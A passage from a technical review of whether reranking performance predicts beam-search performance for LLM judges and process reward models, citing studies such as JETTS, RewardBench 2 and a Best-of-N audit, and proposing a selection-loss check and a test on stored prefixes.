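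As this reasoning predicts, Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on estimated success reranked significantly better with the last step's score, while PRMs trained on human labels or a language model's verdicts did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

The rule used to combine a PRM's step scores in a reranking test often has no effect on which prefixes beam search keeps. If the search ranks prefixes by the score of their newest step, the rule could change only the final choice among finished responses. Changing the rule can therefore move a PRM up or down in a reranking comparison without changing how it guides the search. The rule does affect the search when it is applied to the prefixes themselves, for example by ranking them by their lowest step score so far.

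The rule for combining step scores can change a PRM's accuracy enough to matter. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues obtained 83.0% with Skywork-PRM-7B when they selected responses by minimum step score, 84.4% by last step and 85.8% by average. This 2.8-point range is wider than the gap between any two neighbouring PRMs in She and colleagues' reranking results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was much less sensitive, scoring between 87.4% and 87.8%, so its lead over Skywork was 4.4 points by minimum but 2.0 by average. Qwen's candidate responses also scored 0.8 points higher under majority voting, which uses no PRM scores, so part of its lead probably comes from the responses themselves.

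Liu and colleagues also added up the scores of all responses with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This reduced the lead to 1 point or less under every rule. A common answer tends to win such a vote even if the PRM's scores are poor, so voting can hide differences between PRMs that would matter in a search.

Gan and colleagues used the last step's score for every PRM. If Zhang and colleagues' finding applies to the Supervised PRM, which was trained on human labels, a different scoring rule might have raised its reranking score further, widening the contrast with its poor beam-search results.

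### Whether reranking rewards the wrong skill

Developers often use reranking to decide which version of a PRM to release. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can favor PRMs that judge the final answer instead of the steps. They began to suspect this after training PRMs on different kinds of labels and comparing their reranking results with their results on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

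| Training labels | Reranking accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Estimated success, Zhang and colleagues' data | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Apart from the Math-Shepherd version, which did worst on both measures, the PRMs that were better at finding errors were worse at reranking. But the reranking differences are small. The PRM trained on estimated success beat the one trained on human labels by one point, and about 0.7 of that came from one dataset, Minerva Math. All four PRMs also did worse than majority voting, which reached 66.2%. The reversed order in reranking is therefore a weaker result than the difference in error detection, which is very large.

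The paper's more convincing argument is about how reranking assigns credit. Generators sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and manual checks showed that this happened more often on harder problems. Reranking counts such a response as a success, so a PRM may lose a point for correctly giving it a low score, or gain one for missing the mistake.

Most PRMs miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. On those from the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the error 68.1% of the time, Skywork-PRM-7B 26.6% and Math-Shepherd 12.8%. When the same three PRMs reranked responses to MATH problems, they came in the same order, but their accuracies were much closer, at 88.0%, 87.3% and 85.4%.

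Zhang and colleagues also found that Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two EurusPRM models each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so under the minimum rule these PRMs often select by how good the answer looks. The researchers conclude that such PRMs have drifted towards behaving like ORMs. This is plausible, but a PRM that estimated value well would also show some of this pattern, because the value of a wrong solution often falls to zero only once the answer appears.

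A PRM that relies on the final answer should be at a disadvantage in beam search, where most prefixes don't contain one. This is a reason to doubt that reranking performance predicts beam-search performance. Failing to notice faulty reasoning matters less, because studies of both tasks count a response as correct if its final answer is right. A PRM can therefore miss a mistake that doesn't affect the answer without lowering its score in either task.

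Zhang and colleagues recommend testing PRMs on step-level errors as well as by reranking. In the two studies with paired results, error detection predicted search performance no better than reranking did. Among She and colleagues' ten PRMs, the rank correlation with guided search is 0.71 for ProcessBench and 0.96 for reranking. Among Gan and colleagues' seven, it is 0.64 for both. OVM does far better in beam search than the Supervised PRM, although it scores 37.6 on ProcessBench and the Supervised PRM scores 56.6. However, Liu and colleagues found that PRMs with better error detection generally gave better results in test-time scaling, so error detection is useful but not sufficient.

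### Judges trained to assess steps

R-PRM is both a judge and a PRM. It reads a problem and the steps so far, writes an analysis of the newest step, and then answers "yes" or "no" to whether that step is correct. Its score is the probability of "yes", averaged over ten separate analyses by default.

The researchers trained the model in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B wrote several analyses of steps that people had already labelled, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the human label. In the second stage, they trained the model to prefer analyses that led to correct verdicts over those that did not, which raised its ProcessBench score from 65.2 to 70.4.

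An example from the R-PRM paper shows what a written analysis can add. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not become another prime when its digits are reversed. A solution mentions 19 but fails to check it, then correctly states that 23 becomes 32, which is not prime. The solution is about to give the wrong answer, because 19 also qualifies and is smaller. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave this step a score of 0.99. R-PRM's analysis identified the skipped candidate, and R-PRM gave the step 0.05.

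GenPRM, ThinkPRM and StepWiser, all from 2025, also write out reasoning before they judge a step. The JETTS exception for process-based judging covers them even on its narrowest reading, because they specialise in judging steps. Zhou and colleagues' advice therefore does not support using reranking results to choose among them or to compare them with ordinary judges.

R-PRM came first in both reranking and guided search, so a reranking test would have found it, and its results do not show that the exception was necessary. But this evidence is limited, because R-PRM was the only one of the ten evaluators that wrote out its reasoning, and the search kept a single prefix. Gan and colleagues' experiments are a better reason to keep the exception. They show that a change in training can greatly improve prefix scoring while barely affecting reranking, and a developer of step-level judges could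 easily make such a change.

Ordinary language models can also judge steps when prompted, though they may score lower at reranking this way. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview mark each step of a response as right or wrong, then chose the response with the largest share of correct steps. Average accuracy was 65.3%, versus 67.6% when the same model compared whole responses in pairs. A test of the model's pairwise reranking would therefore be weak evidence of how well it marks steps.

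Step-level judges also weaken the practical case for using reranking as a proxy for beam search. If a reranking test uses the scores of every step, ten responses of ten steps each require 100 step judgments. A ten-step (10,2)-beam search that rates the newest step of each candidate requires about the same number. With ten analyses per step, either test requires about 1,000 analyses per problem. Scoring only the last step would reduce the reranking test to 100 analyses, but it might make R-PRM rerank worse. R-PRM learned from human step labels, and Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on such labels rerank better when all the steps count. Reranking would still let a team reuse the same responses for every judge.

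## How to check the proxy before relying on it

None of the ten judges in the JETTS correlation was built on a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A team choosing among newer judges, or between a judge and a PRM, needs new evidence that reranking performance predicts beam-search performance.

### How researchers have used JETTS since

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FARE, a pair of Salesforce judges with 8 and 20 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million examples of five evaluation tasks, including comparing two responses and finding the wrong steps in a solution. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on JETTS. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, and the JETTS correlation needs testing on newer judges of this kind.

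The researchers used JETTS only for reranking, on MATH, CHAMP, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. JETTS also has search trees for these four datasets, but they ran no beam search, so they did not test whether reranking and beam-search performance correlate. They also had FARE give its verdicts without an explanation, so the results provide little evidence about judges that reason at length. The paper presents reranking as an application in its own right and makes no claim about beam search, but a reader who follows the JETTS advice would take the reranking scores as a forecast of performance on both tasks.

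The results also suggest that reranking will become less useful for comparing judges as they improve. With Llama 8B as the generator, FARE-20B beat SFR-Judge 70B by 14 percentage points on MATH. Adding this to SFR-Judge 70B's score in JETTS puts FARE-20B at about 50%, while a perfect reranker would reach 53.5%. A better judge could gain only three or four more points, so reranking these responses can hardly distinguish FARE-20B from a stronger judge. Beam search leaves more room for improvement because the search trees contain correct answers to many more of the problems.

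The JETTS exception for process-based judging also applies at least partly to FARE. FARE-20B scores 84.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 84.6 for GPT-5. A judge this good at finding wrong steps might do better in beam search than expected from its reranking score. Running it on the existing JETTS trees would test this directly.

### Lessons from tests of reward-model benchmarks

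*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an easily computed benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. On most prompts in the benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The paper compared 113 reward models' scores on this benchmark with how well they chose among 16 responses from a single generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tasks that included mathematics, code and factual questions. The models' average benchmark scores and average reranking results had a correlation of 0.87.

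The correlation of 0.87 is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts reranking, but a high correlation is easier to reach when the models vary widely in quality. If a team is choosing among models whose benchmark scores vary only a third as much, and reranking results scatter around the trend as widely as before, the correlation falls to about 0.51.

The benchmark predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to produce responses that a reward model scores more highly. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce about equally good generators. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the generator, or when its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement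 learning.

Beam search leaves the generator unchanged, as reranking does, but the evaluator's judgments affect what the generator generates next, as they do in reinforcement learning. A benchmark that predicts reranking performance well may therefore predict beam-search performance less well.

An earlier study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), found that a reward model's accuracy predicted its results better in reranking than in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained ten reward models on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard, and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins for it. The rank correlation between a stand-in's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement it delivered was 0.75 in reranking and 0.61 in reinforcement learning. Stand-ins with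 similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results.

They also averaged the reciprocal rank of the most accurate copy (1 if it performed best, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third). The average was 0.63 in reranking and 0.52 in reinforcement learning. A copy that always came second would score 0.5, so picking the most accurate copy often meant missing the best one, which a correlation doesn't show directly.

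The type of problem mattered a great deal. Accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with reranking results on mathematics, while accuracy on code had a correlation of only 0.24 with those results. Testing the reward models on responses from the generator they would later be used with brought no consistent benefit, but these reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, the PRMs whose ranking changed between generators differed in what they had learned to measure, so it is safer to match the generator as well as the type of problem.

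Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one reason why a reward model that is good for reranking can be bad for training. A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is optimal for reranking because it always selects the best candidate, but they prove that training a generator with it can be arbitrarily slow. Training depends on how far apart the scores are, and a perfect ranker might score a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500, which gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter generator, a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were close together improved the generator more slowly than less accurate ones, which ranked at most 66% of the generator's own response pairs correctly.

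Compressed scores would not harm a beam search that only ranks its candidates. But the proof shows that accuracy can be all that matters for one use and insufficient for another. Similarly, accuracy on finished responses is enough for reranking but not for beam search without lookahead.

### An audit of judges' choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) showed that a judge's scores can correlate fairly well with quality overall even when the judge chooses poorly among responses to the same prompt. The audit used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four candidate responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response, and Landesberg compared those scores with reference labels used as a stand-in for true quality.

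Over all responses, the correlation was 0.47. But selecting one of the four responses by GPT-5's score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Landesberg calls this measure recovery. It resembles normalized helpfulness, except that 0 means random choice instead of the greedy response. The judge picked the best response about 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

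The overall correlation was misleading because 81% of the variance in the reference labels was between prompts and only 19% was between responses to the same prompt. A judge can correlate well with the labels by giving low scores to every response to a hard prompt, but this doesn't help it choose among those responses. Suppose a judge scores two responses to an easy prompt 0.9 and 0.8 when their true qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, and scores two responses to a hard prompt 0.3 and 0.2 when their true qualities are 0.2 and 0.3. The overall correlation is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse response for both prompts.

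Within prompts, GPT-5's correlation was only 0.27. The pooled results in the JETTS scatter plot carry a similar risk.

Ties were another problem because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg therefore tried direct comparison on 7,000 pairs of responses. Compared with scoring each response separately, this raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% and reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. However, 500 of the pairs were easy controls, which inflates the result somewhat.

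The benefit of direct comparison disappeared in a full tournament among four responses:

| Judge (number of prompts) | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with pairwise tournament |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100) | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 (40) | 79.8% | 68.6% |

These samples are small, and the pairwise protocol was better on nearly every dataset in JETTS. Still, the reversal is a good reason to test judges under the same protocol they will be used with.

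Landesberg also analysed 512 mathematics problems with answers labelled correct or incorrect. Most of the variance was between responses to the same problem, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. Recovery was still only 30%. In a pilot where all four responses came from one generator, as in JETTS, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the recovery estimate is very imprecise.

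A comparison of five judges on about 500 prompts bears more directly on how to choose one:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. Five judges are too few to show which measure is the better guide. But a proxy can evidently overstate how much a judge will help and still identify the judge that helps most. The JETTS advice depends only on identifying the most helpful judge, so a check should test for that directly.

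Easy cases can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the candidates, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Similarly, in a test of the reranking proxy, a few weak evaluators that fail at both reranking and beam search will raise the correlation between the two without showing that reranking can separate the evaluators under serious consideration.

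### A proposed check

The following procedure is a proposal based on these results, not an established protocol. The audit tested only a single selection among finished responses, so the beam-search steps are extrapolated from its results.

1. Choose evaluators that include close rivals and every type under consideration.
2. Use the datasets, generator and judging protocol planned for the real system.
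3. Run reranking on all the problems and beam search on a random subset of them.
4. Resample the problems to find out how much the results depend on chance.
5. Report how often the two tasks agree on the order of two evaluators, and how much performance the team would lose by picking the reranking winner.

It is important to include evaluators with similar reranking scores in the first step because the clearest reversals among PRMs involved models that were nearly tied in reranking. A team deciding between a judge and a PRM also needs to test both, since agreement among judges doesn't show how judges compare with PRMs. Testing at least two evaluators of each type would help show whether a reversal is specific to one model or affects the whole type.

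The protocol in the second step includes the prompt, the choice between pairwise comparison and single ratings, and whether to use lookahead. For a PRM, it also includes the rule for combining step scores. If the team has not yet decided on lookahead, it should test both options, because reranking is likely to predict beam search better with lookahead than without it.

The size of the subset in the third step depends on how small a difference in accuracy the team needs to detect. Suppose that on 20% of the problems, one of two evaluators succeeds and the other fails. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about 4.5 percentage points with 100 problems, 2.6 with 300 and 1.4 with 1,000. A subset of 300 is therefore enough to detect a difference of more than about 5 points, but not one of 2 points. Every evaluator should work on the same problems, since some are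 much harder than others.

For the fourth step, a computer draws problems at random from the subset, with replacement, until it has as many as the original subset. It keeps each problem's results together, across all evaluators and both tasks, and recalculates the two rankings. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how stable the rankings are. If the reranking winner changes in 40% of the repetitions, the reranking test has not found a clear winner, and a disagreement with beam search is weak evidence against the proxy.

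Resampling individual judge calls, or treating every combination of judge and problem as independent, would make the results look more certain than they are. The evaluators tend to fail on the same hard problems, so 300 problems and ten evaluators do not give 3,000 independent observations.

In the fifth step, the team should count agreement separately for each dataset and generator before averaging. Pooling datasets and generators first would bring back the problem with the JETTS scatter plot. Agreement among the leading rerankers alone is also worth reporting, because pairs with an obvious winner can easily outnumber the pairs that matter most for the decision.

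### The loss from picking the reranking winner

Order agreement treats all mistakes alike, although swapping two equally good evaluators costs nothing. The selection loss measures the cost directly:

selection loss = B(best) − B(chosen)

Here B is beam-search performance, "best" is the evaluator that does best in beam search, and "chosen" is the one that does best in reranking.

The JETTS leaderboard can serve as an example. Skywork-Critic 70B has the highest reranking score of the ten judges, 0.177, and scores 0.132 in beam search. SFR-Judge 70B does best in beam search, with 0.138:

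selection loss = 0.138 − 0.132 = 0.006

Reranking and beam search also put 39 of the 45 pairs of judges in the same order. By both measures, reranking predicts the overall beam-search ranking well.

The result is very different for a team that can run only a small judge and is deciding between SFR-Judge 8B and 12B. The 8B model scores higher in reranking (0.035 versus 0.013), but in beam search it scores 0.001 and the 12B model scores 0.047. Choosing the 8B model for its reranking score therefore gives a selection loss of 0.046, which is almost the whole benefit of using a judge.

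Multiplying these losses by the accuracy gap between greedy responses and perfect selection converts them to percentage points of accuracy. On the hardest level of MATH with Llama 8B, the gap in beam search is about 69 points, so a loss of 0.006 would be 0.4 points and a loss of 0.046 would be 3.2 points. Some of the larger loss may arise because the leaderboard uses different datasets for the two tasks, a problem the second step of the check would avoid.

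Chance tends to inflate the selection loss because the loss can never be negative. If two evaluators are equally good at beam search, one will usually score slightly higher by luck, and about half the time it will not be the one reranking chose. A team can correct for this by splitting the beam-search problems in two, identifying the best evaluator on one half, and calculating the loss on the other. The loss calculated this way can be negative, and it averages zero for equally good evaluators.

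Before it sees the results, the team should decide how much loss it can accept. If the upper end of the resampled range for the loss is below that limit, the team can reasonably use reranking to choose among similar evaluators. If not, it can work out how many of the top rerankers it would need to keep to include the beam-search winner. For the full JETTS list that number is two, so running beam search on only the top two rerankers would have found the best judge.

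### A cheaper test on stored prefixes

A team that cannot afford even a partial beam-search test could check whether its evaluators rank prefixes well. This intermediate test, also a proposal, uses prefixes whose values the team has estimated in advance:

1. For each problem, collect ten prefixes of the same number of steps.
2. Have the generator complete each prefix many times, and record the share of completions that reach the correct answer.
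3. Have each evaluator rank the ten prefixes without seeing the completions.
4. Compare the values of the prefixes it would keep with those of the prefixes it would discard.

Yu and colleagues used completions in a similar way to explain failed searches, but here the purpose would be to compare evaluators before running any search.

A version of recovery can summarise the results. Suppose the ten prefixes have values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.40, and the best five average 0.60. An evaluator keeps the prefixes with values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and one of those with 0.3, which average 0.46:

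prefix recovery = (0.46 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.30

The evaluator achieved 30% of the possible improvement over random selection. It also kept the best prefix, which the average only partly reflects, so the team should also report how often the evaluator keeps the best prefix.

With 16 completions, the estimate for a prefix whose true value is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.18, so a single pair is informative only if the estimates are far apart. Averaging over several hundred problems removes most of this noise. Errors in the estimates make the best five prefixes look better than they are, but this lowers every evaluator's recovery by the same proportion, so the ranking of evaluators doesn't change.

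The prefixes should come from several depths, because an evaluator may be good at judging nearly complete solutions and poor at judging opening lines. Testing three depths with 16 completions per prefix requires 480 completions for each problem. The team generates these only once and can reuse them for every later evaluator. A pairwise judge then needs 270 calls per problem, less than a third of what a full ten-step search can take. For the generators in JETTS, the existing search trees might provide rough estimates without new generation, since many prefixes in them already lead to several finished responses. But one of every two extensions in those trees is greedy, so the estimates would not describe ordinary sampling.

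This test would be most useful for evaluators like Gan and colleagues' Supervised PRM, which improved on a single response in reranking but made results worse in beam search. The PRM's training suggests that it scored prefixes poorly and that this caused the worse results. If so, the test would probably have revealed the poor scores.

A test on stored prefixes can't measure how an evaluator's selections change the candidates it scores later. An evaluator that overrates a certain kind of opening will fill its beam with similar prefixes, which may be rare in the stored set. Taking some of the deeper prefixes from trial searches guided by different evaluators would reduce this problem. But if the leading evaluators perform similarly on stored prefixes, only a beam-search run can show which is better.
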